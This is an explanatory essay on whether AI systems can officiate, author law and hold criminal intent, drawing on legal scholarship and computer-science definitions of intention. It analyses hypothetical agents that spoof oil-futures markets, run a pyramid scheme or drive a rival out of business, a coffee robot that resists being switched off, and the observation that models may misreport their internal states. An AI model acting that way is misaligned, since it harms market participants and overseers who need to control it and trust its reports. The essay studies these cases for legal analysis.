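The person who leads a wedding does not have to consent to anything, which makes that role easier to automate. Amateurs now conduct most weddings in the United States (Douglas, 2026). A robot called I-Fairy led a wedding in Tokyo in 2010, and a couple in Colorado had ChatGPT lead theirs in 2023. Neither wedding tested whether a machine can marry people, because Japanese couples marry by registering with their local authority and Colorado lets couples solemnise their own marriages. Where the law requires an authorised officiant, an unauthorised machine, whatever it intended, would be like Austin's stranger who names the ship without the authority to do so.

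### Oaths

An oath needs less exact wording than a Dutch wedding. In *R v Kemble* (1990), the English Court of Appeal accepted the oath of a Muslim witness who had sworn on the New Testament, because the oath appeared binding to the court and he considered it binding on his conscience. He did not need to share the beliefs the ceremony expressed. Under the Oaths Act 1978, an oath is valid even if the person taking it has no religion, much as an atheist can validly baptise.

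The witness did need to accept that the oath bound him. Courts normally assume that a witness who has sworn accepts this, and they can ask him if there is any doubt. Nobody else can accept the oath for him. A lawyer can draft an affidavit, a written statement made on oath, but the witness has to swear to it, usually from his own knowledge.

In 2010 an employee of the American lender GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, including affidavits about facts he had not checked. The practice became known as robo-signing. A program that had processed every loan file would have had more information about the loans than he did, but it could not have been convicted of perjury, so its findings would have been evidence that a person had to vouch for, not sworn testimony.

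Signing without checking is also a risk when AI helps draft a document. In *Kohls v Ellison* (2025), a federal judge in Minnesota excluded an expert's declaration about deepfakes because it contained citations that GPT-4o had invented. The expert, Jeff Hancock of Stanford, had signed it under penalty of perjury, which the judge wrote is not a mere formality.

### Why the statutes leave these acts out

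E-SIGN, the federal law on electronic contracts, does not apply to wills or to state law on adoption, divorce and other family matters. It also excludes court papers and some important notices, such as eviction notices. UETA, the model state law, excludes wills as well. These exclusions exist partly because the statutes are about commerce. UETA's drafters commented that people make wills on their own and are unlikely to use them in a business transaction. The exclusions leave electronic wills to other laws, and several states have since allowed them.

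Lawyers usually give deeper reasons for keeping formalities. Two well-known American articles from 1941, one by Lon Fuller and the other by Ashbel Gulliver and Catherine Tilson, argued that formalities preserve evidence and protect people from acting rashly or under pressure. Other lawyers add that choices about marriage and inheritance are too personal to leave to anyone else.

Evidence matters a great deal for wills because, as the Law Commission points out, a court may have to judge a will decades after the testator signed it, when she cannot explain it, and forgers are most often people close to her. This is a good reason to require security, but not paper. The Commission would allow electronic wills made on a reliable system, with witnesses attending by video if necessary (Legal Futures, *Electronic wills at heart of overhaul of 188-year-old law*). The reliability standard would rule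 out most of what people think of as electronic signing, such as a typed name or a pasted image (Patterson, *Electronic Wills after Modernising Wills Law*, 2026). The government was still considering the proposals in June 2026 (Hansard, *Modernising Wills*, 2026).

The Commission also wants to let courts accept a document or recording that breaks the rules if it shows the testator's clear and settled wishes. AI makes this riskier, because software can now imitate a person's prose and voice. But the need for evidence is not in principle an objection to a will made by an AI agent, since the agent could log every step.

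The need for caution is a better argument against using an agent. A website can make a person wait a day or answer questions on a video call before she signs, and this may slow her down as effectively as a visit to a solicitor's office would. But these steps don't work if her agent completes them for her.

A friend, however careful and honest, cannot make someone's will for her, because the choice is personal. English law applies that principle unevenly. The Court of Protection can make a will for someone who lacks the capacity to make one, but no person or court can consent to a marriage for her. Yet marrying takes less mental capacity than making a will. The Law Commission warns that someone can marry a confused elderly person for her money, and the marriage automatically revokes her will even if she can no longer make another. Most people don't know about this rule, so it often has an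 effect that nobody intended, and the Commission wants to abolish it.

This difference matters for AI that predicts what people want. Language models already do this fairly well for missing contract terms. A good prediction of how a woman would have divided her property could help a court that has to make a will for her, but an equally good prediction of whom she would marry could not replace her consent to the marriage.

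### Laws that no person wrote

In November 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written an ordinance that the city's 35-member council had already passed. He had typed a 49-word prompt, and the chatbot had produced the full draft, including its justifications. He had kept this quiet because he thought the council members would refuse to vote on the ordinance if they knew.

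Rabanos and Spaić (2025), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, use the case to test a common view in legal philosophy, that a text becomes law only if an authority intends to make it law. They argue that ChatGPT has no intentions. If so, either the intention behind the ordinance came from a human, or a law does not need an author who intends to make it law.

They distinguish three intentions that an AI system might borrow from a person: to make law at all, to make a law with a particular text, and to change how people behave. A person who drafts a law with a model's help has all three, except perhaps for the passages the model wrote. Rosário intended to make law and to change behaviour, but on their account nobody intended the particular text, because ChatGPT chose the words. If an AI system made laws without any prompt, there would be no human intention to borrow.

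Their analysis of the Brazilian case puts too much weight on the prompt. The council's vote made the ordinance law, not anything Rosário typed. The councillors had a definite text before them and voted to enact it, so they intended to make a law with those words even though none of them had written it. A testator adopts her lawyer's draft in the same way. Legislators regularly vote for bills that staff or lobbyists wrote, and some do so without reading them, though failing to read the document would be a more serious problem for a will.

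A judge who later has to interpret an unclear phrase may want to know why the drafter chose it, which a human drafter might be able to explain. The councillors who voted may have had no view about the phrase, and the chatbot also generated the justifications.

Rabanos and Spaić prefer the view that law needs no author with intentions, because a text can be law if a community uses it as law. They draw on the Swedish philosopher Karl Olivecrona, who thought statutes work as commands without a commander, since people feel bound by whatever has gone through the right procedure and carries the label "law". They also discuss Francesca Poggi, who keeps a limited role for intention. She thinks legislators share an intention to follow a procedure and accept its result as law, but not an intention about what the text means.

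Rabanos and Spaić's final thought experiment is about a tribe that finds a book of rules in the woods and decides to live by it. A member of the tribe then discovers that the text came from a thousand cats jumping on typewriters, and that a person collected the pages that happened to make sense. Rabanos and Spaić think the book can still be law, which seems right. But the tribe held a meeting and chose to adopt it, so the example shows that a legal text does not need a writer who meant it, not that a text can become law without anyone meaning to adopt it. Custom is better evidence for the second claim, since it can develop without a decision, but the Porto Alegre ordinance was not a custom. The argument also would not apply to wills, because a family meeting could not turn a text typed by the cats into the will of a dead relative who had never seen it.

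The US Justice Department made a similar distinction in a 2005 opinion on how presidents sign bills. It advised that a president may have someone else put his signature on a bill, but may not delegate the decision to sign it. When Congress extended parts of the Patriot Act in 2011, Barack Obama was in France and had a machine in Washington sign the bill.

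## Can an AI system have a guilty mind?

A will takes effect only if the testator meant it, but a person can be killed without anyone intending it. In criminal law, the actor's mens rea (Latin for "guilty mind") mainly determines whether he deserves punishment and how much. Because the penalty can be prison, criminal courts are less willing than contract courts to rely on how a person's conduct appears, and most serious crimes have a subjective test, based on the defendant's actual state of mind.

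### Four levels of mens rea

The Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, ranks mens rea in four levels. Suppose a shopkeeper burns down his shop for the insurance money, and the tenant upstairs dies. He killed her purposely if he wanted her dead. He killed her knowingly if he wanted only the money but was practically certain that she would die. He was reckless if he was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that she was at home and lit the fire anyway. He was negligent if it never occurred to him that anyone lived there, although he should have realized it from her curtains and doorbell. Under the Code, a purposeful or knowing killing is murder, a reckless one is usually manslaughter, and a negligent one is the lesser crime of negligent homicide.

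Jurors have to infer the shopkeeper's state of mind from what he did. If the sprinklers put out his first fire and he blocked the tenant's door before lighting another, they will probably conclude that he wanted her dead. If he had wished her goodnight on the stairs an hour earlier, he knew she was there. A warning from a neighbour would be evidence of recklessness. He cannot protect himself by refusing to look upstairs, which lawyers call wilful blindness, because the Code treats awareness of a high probability that she was there as knowledge unless he actually believed she was not. Negligence is an objective test, so the jurors need only decide what a reasonable person would have noticed.

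In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had taken old bomb casings from an air force range and said he thought they were abandoned. The opinion is famous for insisting on a guilty mind, but it also accepts that juries ordinarily infer intent from the circumstances, as the legal scholars Gervais and Nay point out in *The Phantom Agent* (2026).

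Some offences require no mens rea. In Alabama, someone who sells alcohol to a minor is guilty even if he honestly believed the customer was an adult. Legislatures mostly use this rule, called strict liability, for minor offences, where they want sellers to take care and it would be hard to prove what each seller believed. The philosopher Antony Duff objects that strict liability condemns innocent people as wrongdoers. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, note that this objection has much less force for a machine, which has no obvious claim to protection from undeserved punishment.

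An AI system might be hard to convict even of a strict liability offence, because these offences still require a voluntary act. The Code does not count reflexes or movements during sleep as voluntary. If an act is voluntary only when a conscious mental state guides it, a machine without consciousness never acts voluntarily. Abbott and Sarch suggest that a legislature could avoid the problem by giving AI systems a duty not to cause certain harms, since failing to perform a duty can also be an offence.

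### Could a machine meet the definitions?

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli law professor, is the best-known defender of criminal liability for machines. In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), he set out three models. In two of them, a person is liable for what the system does, either because they used it to commit the crime or because the crime was a natural and probable consequence of how they built or used it. In the third, the system itself is liable.

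Hallevy argues that AI systems can be directly liable for crimes. A crime consists of external elements, such as taking someone's property, and internal elements, such as knowing that it belongs to someone else. If an AI system meets every element, he sees no reason to exempt it. He adds that the law already convicts corporations, which have no minds of their own, and finds "no substantive legal difference" between them and AI systems.

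The comparison with corporations is weaker than it looks. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom courts can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such human. Software is also not yet a legal person, so it cannot be guilty of a crime whose definition applies only to persons, even if it meets the rest of the definition.

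Hallevy may be less eager to prosecute machines than his reputation suggests. In the preface to a book on the subject, he writes that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on technological systems yet, but that this "odd consequence" is inevitable unless the basic definitions of criminal law change. His argument is thus partly a warning about how little those definitions require.

*AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (Lagioia and Sartor, 2019) examines the definitions more closely, testing the act, the mental state and the capacity for responsibility separately. Its main example is the Random Darknet Shopper, a program that a group of artists launched in 2014. Each week the program had $100 in bitcoin to spend on one randomly chosen item from an online black market, and the artists displayed its purchases at a show in Switzerland. It bought fake designer jeans, a set of fire brigade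 master keys and ten ecstasy pills. The authorities seized the program along with the pills. Three months later, the prosecutor dropped the case, reasoning that the public interest in the questions the artwork raised justified possessing the drugs.

Lagioia and Sartor think the program clearly performed the act of buying drugs. A criminal act is an outward event, and sending an order over the internet is enough.

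Lagioia and Sartor divide the mental state into awareness and intention. A system is aware of its situation if it takes in information, combines it into a picture of what is going on and predicts what will happen next, as a chess computer does. For intention, they rely on Bratman's theory that intentions are plans an agent has committed itself to. Computer scientists have built programs on this model, with separate stores for beliefs, goals and plans. If such a program is told to find the cheapest copy of a song within 15 minutes, it searches, comes to believe that one seller has the best price and adopts a plan to buy from that seller. Lagioia and Sartor say the program then intends to buy the song.

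By this standard, the actual Random Darknet Shopper does poorly. It may have intended to buy something, but it chose at random, and there is no evidence that it identified the pills as drugs. Lagioia and Sartor therefore imagine more capable versions. In the hardest version, the program knows what it is buying and means to buy it, while the artists neither intended the purchase nor took an unreasonable risk. Only the program then has mens rea, and no court can convict it.

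The song-buying program shows how easily a system can meet a functional test of intention. Anyone who thinks a guilty mind involves more than a selected plan will see this as a reason to reject the test. But Lagioia and Sartor give a good argument for distinguishing between a machine's mental states even if nobody punishes machines. One medical robot gives a patient a drug without knowing about an allergy, and the patient dies. Another knows about the allergy and gives the drug to avoid the cost of treating the patient. Engineers who recorded both deaths simply as malfunctions would miss that the first robot needs better information and the second needs different goals.

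Abbott and Sarch sketch tests for purpose, knowledge and recklessness that a court could apply to software. An AI system acts with the purpose of causing an outcome if it watches for ways to make the outcome more likely and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. It knows a fact if it shows enough of the behaviour that goes with knowing it, such as confirming it when asked, relying on it in its plans and revising those plans if it turns out to be false. It is reckless if it knows, in this sense, of a substantial risk and proceeds anyway.

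The tests leave some hard cases. Suppose a self-driving car has learned that it drives more reliably when there are fewer shadows on the road, and it hits pedestrians because they cast shadows. Abbott and Sarch suspect that it hits them intentionally, as a means to its goal, as a man who kills a relative for an inheritance kills purposely. That seems right if the car steers towards them, but knowledge or recklessness is a better description if it merely fails to avoid them.

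### Two ways to avoid the question

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School say they think courts do not need to find mental states in machines. They observe that if liability requires intention and AI systems have none, people could escape liability by using AI. They propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and use the program would have to take reasonable care.

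Ayres and Balkin's justification depends on why subjective tests exist. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a case about online threats must show that the defendant had some awareness that others would find his words threatening. Without this requirement, people might censor themselves for fear of a mistaken conviction. Ayres and Balkin reply that this reason does not apply to a program, because it has no liberty to protect and no fear of prosecution.

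Gervais and Nay are more willing to say that AI systems have intent, at least for legal purposes. They argue that intent has always been a tool for deciding when a contract binds, who deserves blame and which risks need attention. Judges infer purpose from the way someone persists and adapts, and Gervais and Nay report experiments in which AI agents behaved that way. They would let courts treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people or companies that deployed the agent.

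In contract law this mostly restates what the statutes on electronic agents already provide. In criminal law, Gervais and Nay do not attribute guilt in the same way. They think courts should not find intent in the machine itself, because punishment presupposes someone who can bear blame. They also do not transfer the agent's purpose to its user. They use the evidence that agents persist and adapt to show what the user must have known about the risks, so the user's guilt still depends on his own state of mind.

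### Reaching the person behind the act

Someone who uses another person as an instrument to commit a crime is guilty of it himself. In an old English case, Saunders gave a poisoned apple to his wife, who ate some and handed the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, and his wife, who knew nothing about the poison, was innocent. Lawyers call her an innocent agent. The doctrine also covers an adult who sends a five-year-old to deliver drugs, and it would easily cover a man who programs an AI agent to steal.

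A person who sends a sophisticated AI agent to commit a crime should not escape liability by arguing that the agent has mens rea of its own and is therefore not innocent. A young child may understand that he is delivering drugs, but the law treats him as innocent because of his age, and the adult who sent him remains liable. An AI agent without legal personality is in a similar position.

Innocent agency does not apply when the person behind the act did not expect the crime. Abbott and Sarch explain that this person must have intended the agent to bring about the prohibited result, or at least have known that it would.

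Prosecutors can sometimes rely on foreseeable consequences instead. If a gang agrees to rob a bank and one of them shoots a guard, some legal systems hold the others liable for the killing because a reasonable person would have foreseen it. Under the same rule, someone who sends an AI agent to steal from one account may also be guilty when it empties others. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, similarly asks whether the user foresaw the further crime as possible. Such foresight used to be enough to convict an accomplice in English law, but the UK Supreme Court ruled in *R v Jogee* (2016) that it is only evidence of intention.

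Neither version of the rule covers a consequence that nobody could have foreseen. *Felony murder*, an American doctrine, goes further. If a burglar startles a homeowner who then dies of a heart attack, the burglar may be guilty of murder even though he thought the house was empty. Abbott and Sarch suggest a similar offence for people who cause harm through a criminal use of AI, such as hackers whose program unexpectedly shuts down a power grid while stealing money. This offence would require an underlying crime. Abbott and Sarch also imagine a program that buys class materials for Harvard students and learns from their online discussions to order radioactive material, which kills some of the students. If the program's makers and the university took reasonable care and had lawful aims, they committed no underlying crime, so the offence would not apply.

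How precisely someone must foresee the harm also matters. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that developers should not escape civil liability just because the path to an injury was novel or obscure. That is reasonable for awarding damages, but a prison sentence should require foresight of something more specific than some kind of harm.

Recklessness doesn't require a plan to commit a crime. Gervais and Nay propose looking at the decision to deploy the system. A company that releases an AI agent into hospitals, knowing that the agent pursues its goals in ways nobody can fully control, may be consciously taking an unjustifiable risk. If the company avoided testing the agent because it didn't want to know what the agent would do, a court could treat this as wilful blindness.

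But almost everyone who uses an AI agent knows that it might do something unexpected, and this general awareness cannot make them all criminals. Lagioia and Sartor consider extending recklessness to users who know that an agent might commit a certain kind of crime, even if they do not foresee the particular crime. This would cover the artists if they knew that the Shopper might make illegal purchases but never thought of ecstasy. Abbott and Sarch warn that a broader rule, making it a crime to build a system that might foreseeably cause some serious harm, would probably make most early developers of the internet guilty.

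Krook is mainly concerned with AI agents that hire people. An agent with a credit card can already hire workers through platforms such as Fiverr, or through RentAHuman, a site where AI agents post jobs for humans. Suppose a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up a pyramid scheme, hiring people to register a company, handle the finances and organise weekly meetings. The user checks on the agent weeks later and is shocked to find the scheme.

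Krook concludes that perhaps nobody is guilty. The user and the developer did not intend a crime, the AI agent is not a legal person, and the workers are innocent agents unless they knew what was going on. Unlike in the poisoned apple case, where a guilty person acted through an innocent one, no human with the relevant intention acted through the workers.

The example probably overstates the gap. Workers who attended the weekly meetings would almost certainly notice that members earned money by recruiting other members. The user would also struggle to plead ignorance if he kept the money and let the scheme run after discovering it. The gap is clearer when each worker does something ordinary, such as renting a van or driving it to an address, and the crime is over before anyone sees the whole plan.

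To close the gap, Krook would make users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Users who accept such risks in return for an agent's benefits might have little cause for complaint if the penalty were a fine. It would be much harsher to convict a man who was paid to drive a van and had no reason to suspect anything, and Duff's objection to punishing the innocent applies fully to him.

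An AI system can also encourage a crime without arranging it. In 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who had a crossbow, on royal grounds. He had told a chatbot on the companion app Replika that he planned to kill the Queen, and it had answered, "That's very wise." English law requires very little encouragement to make someone an accessory. In *R v Giannetto* (1997), the Court of Appeal thought it would be enough if a man replied "oh goody" when he heard that someone planned to kill his wife. Krook thinks a human who had sent Chail the chatbot's messages would probably have been guilty too. But an accessory must intend to encourage the crime, and when the messages come from a chatbot, it is unclear whether anyone had that intention.

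### Orders that nobody means to fill

Gervais and Nay mention a trading system that develops market manipulation on its own. Spoofing, a form of manipulation, is a good test because its definition depends on intent. Since 2010, the US Commodity Exchange Act has prohibited placing a bid or offer "with the intent to cancel" it before anyone accepts. Cancelling an order is otherwise lawful, and honest traders often do it as prices change.

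Suppose a fund manager tells an AI agent to trade oil futures as profitably as it can. The price is $70.00 a barrel, and the agent plans to buy 100 contracts of 1,000 barrels each. It first offers to sell 2,000 contracts at slightly above the market price. Other traders think a large seller has arrived, and the price falls to $69.95. The agent buys its 100 contracts, saving $5,000, and cancels the large offer. It does the same thing the next day.

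If the agent uses a language model, its log may contain a plan to push the price down with a large sell order and cancel it before anyone accepts it. Under a functional account, this is clear evidence of purpose, because cancelling the order was part of the plan when the agent placed it. The log is not conclusive, however, because a system may misreport its own internal states, as Lagioia and Sartor warn.

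An agent that learned purely by trial and error may have no written plan. It has only learned that placing orders in some conditions and cancelling them in others is profitable, and the same is true of a program that trades honestly. Following Abbott and Sarch's test for purpose, investigators could replay the day with a buyer about to accept the large offer at a good price, which nobody could do with a human trader. An honest program would sometimes let the sale go through. If the agent withdraws the offer every time, it is steering towards cancellation.

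An agent that never sets aside collateral for the large sale behaves as if it knows that the sale will not happen. Knowledge alone would not be enough for spoofing, nor should it be, because a firm that continually quotes prices to both buyers and sellers also knows that it will cancel nearly all its orders, but it would honour any that someone accepted in time.

The agent is reckless in the functional sense if it predicts that its offer will probably mislead other traders and places it anyway. However, under the Code, a reckless person "consciously" disregards a risk, so a court would have to decide whether "consciously" requires experience or only that the agent took the risk into account. For negligence, the court would have to decide whether to compare the agent with a careful human trader or a well-designed trading program. None of these findings would allow a conviction, because the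 Act applies to persons.

The manager did not intend to cancel anything when he gave the instruction. His position changes if he reads the log after a week and lets the agent continue. He then knows what it will do, and a jury could easily infer that he wants it to, which would make the agent his instrument. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the first criminal spoofing case to reach a federal appeals court, the court upheld the conviction of a trader who had used software to place and cancel orders. On one exchange, other traders had filled about 36% of his small orders and less than 0.1% of his large ones. His programmer also gave direct evidence, testifying that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy". The manager never made such a request, so the prosecution would have to rely on what he learned later.

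If the manager's broker warns him about the cancelled orders and he stops opening the reports, a court can treat his wilful blindness as knowledge. If all he knew from the start was that trading agents sometimes discover manipulative strategies, he was at most reckless. Recklessness is not enough for spoofing, because Congress wrote only "intent" in the definition, though a neighbouring clause of the Act covers "reckless disregard" for orderly trading while a market is closing. If the possibility never occurred to him, he was merely negligent, and he is not guilty of spoofing in that case either.

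The developer is further from the trades. A company that sells the agent to thousands of funds may be practically certain that some copy will spoof somewhere, but this does not show that it intended any particular order to be cancelled. The company was probably reckless if its own tests revealed the strategy and it released the agent without a safeguard, and probably negligent if it never ran such tests. Jitesh Thakkar's firm wrote software for a trader who admitted spoofing. In 2019, a judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors then dropped the case. Thakkar had discussed with the trader what the software should do, whereas the developer of a general trading agent may never have heard of the fund manager.

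So on the original facts the agent may have the intent that the offence requires, while neither human does. Ayres and Balkin's approach would address this by presuming that the agent intended to cancel and then asking whether the manager and the developer took reasonable care. This works well for a civil penalty but less well if the manager could go to prison. Unlike the agent, he has liberty to protect, and honest traders who cancel orders for ordinary reasons might stop using agents for fear of prosecution. Ayres and Balkin give these same reasons for keeping subjective tests for humans. Their worked examples concern defamation and copyright, where prison is not at stake.

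Gervais and Nay suggest that legislatures could instead make it a crime to deploy an inadequately controlled system in a high-risk setting, whether or not harm follows. The Model Penal Code's existing offence of this type covers only danger of death or serious injury, so covering a spoofing agent would require a new offence. Gervais and Nay also warn that too broad an offence could discourage useful innovation.

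### Blame and punishment

Even if the trading agent meets a functional definition of intent, blaming it may seem pointless. Criminal conviction condemns a wrongdoer, and condemnation makes sense only if he could have understood why the act was wrong and refrained. Duff describes a responsible agent as one who can recognise and respond to the reasons that bear on his situation. A person may be excused if a drug destroyed his self-control, even though he knew what he was doing.

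Lagioia and Sartor reply with the example of a "partial psychopath", who knows the law and can calculate the consequences of breaking it but feels no concern for victims. Courts generally hold such people responsible. An AI agent could likewise identify the rule against spoofing, predict the penalty and take both into account. Some scholars, including Stephen Morse, argue that partial psychopaths should not face criminal punishment because they cannot grasp moral reasons. Lagioia and Sartor think this concern is about people's fundamental rights, so it would not protect a machine unless the machine had such rights too.

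The comparison with psychopaths shows that criminal responsibility does not require remorse. It gives weaker support to the claim that machines can be responsible, because a psychopath still cares what happens to him and so fears prison, whereas an AI agent avoids a fine only if its goals give it a reason to.

Abbott and Sarch respond to the related objection that only something that can suffer can be punished. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart defined punishment as involving consequences "normally considered unpleasant". Abbott and Sarch point out that the offender need not find them unpleasant. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway, wanted to be imprisoned to advance his political aims, but his sentence was still a punishment.

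Abbott and Sarch also consider whether an AI system has interests that a penalty could harm. Philippa Foot held that things can be good or bad for a plant because of how its kind lives and reproduces. By similar reasoning, things might be good or bad for an AI system because of its functions. But Joel Feinberg held that having interests requires desires and some awareness. Abbott and Sarch suggest that even if Feinberg is right, a court could convict an AI system without punishing it, as a public statement that its conduct was wrong. People might reasonably see that as an empty gesture, especially the traders who lost money to the agent.

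Punishment could be useful even if the machine did not deserve it. Lagioia and Sartor imagine fines from a fund that belongs to the AI system, or a ban from a market in which it values trading, though they do not recommend this at present. Gervais and Nay doubt that such penalties would work, since an agent can reappear as another copy. Moreover, a threatened fine influences the trading agent only if its developers have trained it to weigh fines against profits, and they could train it not to spoof instead. An agent that weighs fines against profits will also break the law whenever the profit is large enough. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes designing AI agents to obey the law.

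Abbott and Sarch conclude that there is a coherent case for punishing AI but that the drawbacks are too great. Courts would need expert evidence about each system's mental states, and legislatures would have to make AI systems legal persons, which might gradually acquire rights, as corporations have. Abbott and Sarch prefer to expand civil liability and perhaps to designate a "Responsible Person" for each system. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer by default. The Responsible Person would commit a crime by negligently or recklessly failing to supervise the system. In the spoofing example, the prosecution would then have to prove only what the Responsible Person did or failed to do, not the agent's state of mind.

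## Do today's AI systems have anything that counts as an intention?

A court can punish the person responsible for an AI agent without examining the agent's own state of mind. But engineers often need to know whether the agent was aiming at a harmful result or caused it by accident while pursuing something else. Computer scientists have defined intention precisely enough to use in calculations, and experiments and two serious incidents have since provided some evidence about actual AI systems.

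### A bakery and its rival

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) bases its definition of intention on the idea that someone who acts to bring about a result loses that reason to act if the result is going to happen anyway. A man who waters his garden for the sake of the tomatoes, for example, has no need to when it rains. The definition assumes that the agent has probabilistic beliefs about how the world works and a utility, a number for how much it values each possible outcome. The agent intends to affect an outcome if some other action would be at least as good once that outcome is fixed at the value the chosen action would have given it.

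Suppose an AI agent sets prices for a bakery and is considering a month of half-price bread. The discount would lose €3,000, but the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the discount would also put the bakery across the street out of business, which would be worth €8,000. The discount's expected value is therefore 0.8 × 8,000 − 3,000 = €3,400. Leaving prices alone has an expected value of zero, so the agent chooses the discount.

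To test whether the agent intended to affect the rival's survival, we can suppose that, whatever the bread cost, the rival would close in exactly the cases where the discount would have closed it. Leaving prices alone would then be worth 0.8 × 8,000 = €6,400, more than the €3,400 from cutting them. The agent would have no reason to cut prices, so it did intend to affect whether the rival survived. It intended the closure in particular because it valued that result most among those it thought possible. The discount also makes the queue outside longer, but the agent would cut prices even if the queue were going to be long anyway, so the longer queue is a side effect.

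Now suppose the bread is about to go stale, so selling it at half price earns €3,000 that would otherwise be lost. Suppose also that the rival's customers would never come to this bakery, so the agent gains nothing if the rival closes. The agent still puts the chance of closure at 80%, but it would cut prices even if the rival were closing anyway, because the discount would still earn €3,000. In this case it does not intend the closure, although an observer would see the same discount and the same closure as before.

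An agent may have two reasons for an action, either of which would be enough on its own. If the sale earns €3,000 and the closure is worth €8,000, the discount is worth €9,400. The agent would still cut prices to sell the bread if the closure were guaranteed, and to close the rival if the sale were guaranteed. Under a test that fixed one outcome at a time, it would therefore count as intending neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by allowing several outcomes to be fixed together, as long as each one makes a difference. With both guaranteed, leaving prices alone is also worth €9,400, so the agent intended both.

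A lawyer would worry most about the agent with the stale bread, which foresaw the closure and carried on. Ashton (2021) wrote the definitions in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* with legal categories in mind, and kept them semi-formal so that they would not depend on a particular kind of AI. They include oblique intent, which is roughly what the Model Penal Code calls acting knowingly. Oblique intent requires practical certainty, so a 99% chance would be enough but an 80% chance probably would not. In a companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton added this category to the earlier formulas, warning that a narrow definition of intent lets an actor pass off unacceptable results as side effects. The added definitions can be applied without knowing the agent's utility function, which helps because nobody can read one off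 a language model.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) refines the same test in three steps and applies it to the world as the agent believes it to be. If the pricing agent wrongly thinks that its rival is close to bankruptcy, it still intends the closure. The paper also shows how an agent can intend things that nobody asked for. A robot sent to fetch coffee needs beans and a working espresso machine. It also needs to stay switched on until the coffee is ready. If it resists someone reaching for the switch, it intends to stay on, because it would have no reason to resist if it were guaranteed to stay on.

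These definitions distinguish intended from unintended results for an agent that already has beliefs and preferences, but they don't show that a system has any. A programmer could write the pricing agent in a few lines, with three numbers in place of its preferences, and it would meet the definitions as easily as Dennett's chess computer. It could also recalculate an hour later and drop the discount, so it lacks the commitment that Bratman thought essential to a plan. But the test is practical, because an investigator only has to change the situation, for example by telling a language model that the rival is closing anyway, and see whether it still cuts the price of bread.

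### Scoring a system for intention

Legal scholars have tried to measure something broader. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to score AI systems on how far they behave like something with intentions, setting aside whether the systems are conscious. Their test has five dimensions:

- purpose, or behaviour organised around a stable objective
- foresight of later consequences
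- volition, meaning action that the system starts by itself rather than in reply to a prompt
- temporal commitment, or keeping to a plan over time and through interruptions
- coherence between means and ends

Each dimension gets a score from 0 to 4, and the average places the system on one of five levels. A system with an average below 1.0 is at level 0 and merely reacts. Level 3 starts at 3.0, and level 4 starts at 3.6. A level 4 system pursues goals persistently and is largely self-directed.

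Chiappetta and Mahari have not yet applied their test to any AI models. Their one worked example is an imaginary system that drafts contracts for a lawyer, revises clauses without being told to, and continues over many rounds. They estimate its score at about 3.0. They call the test a proposal and say that its thresholds are provisional, human raters may disagree, and a system might behave differently when it is being scored.

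Averaging is a poor way to combine the scores. A system with full marks for foresight, volition, commitment and coherence but a zero for purpose would average 3.2, higher than the contract drafter's score, even though it is hard to say what a system without any purpose could intend. Requiring a minimum score in each dimension would be closer to how courts treat intent.

They also claim that engineers decide how much of this behaviour a system has. Shortening its memory lowers its temporal commitment, and making it wait for instructions lowers its volition. They recommend that developers keep most systems at level 1 or 2 unless there is a reason to go higher. A rule-maker could therefore require a machine with fewer intentions rather than ask whether it has any. Religious authorities and courts don't have this option with humans.

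### "Did you mean to say that?"

Anscombe thought that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing themselves. Language models readily produce explanations of what they meant, but they were trained on text in which people explain themselves, so these explanations are weak evidence. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) looked for evidence that does not rest solely on the model's own reports. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first published the study in 2025.

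Lindsey altered a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. He found the pattern that goes with a known concept, added it while the model was doing something unrelated, and asked the model whether it noticed anything. He could check the answer because he knew which concept he had added. The best models sometimes detected the change and named the concept. According to VentureBeat, they succeeded only about 20% of the time even in the best conditions, and they often made up details. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

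Another of Lindsey's experiments bears directly on intention. He inserted a word into the model's side of a conversation as if the model had produced it, for example the reply "bread" in a conversation about a crooked picture. When asked whether it meant to say that, the model tended to respond that the word was a mistake. When Lindsey also planted the matching concept in the model's activations at an earlier point, the model tended to accept the word as its own.

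The conversation was the same both times, so the model was not judging only by whether "bread" made sense there. Its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, roughly on whether it had been inclined to say the word. This is some evidence for a functional account of intention, because something inside the model plays part of the role that a prior intention plays in a person. But the result also shows that the model can take responsibility for a word it never chose. A theologian who rejects the intention of a hypnotised minister would be unlikely to accept an intention that a researcher put into a model.

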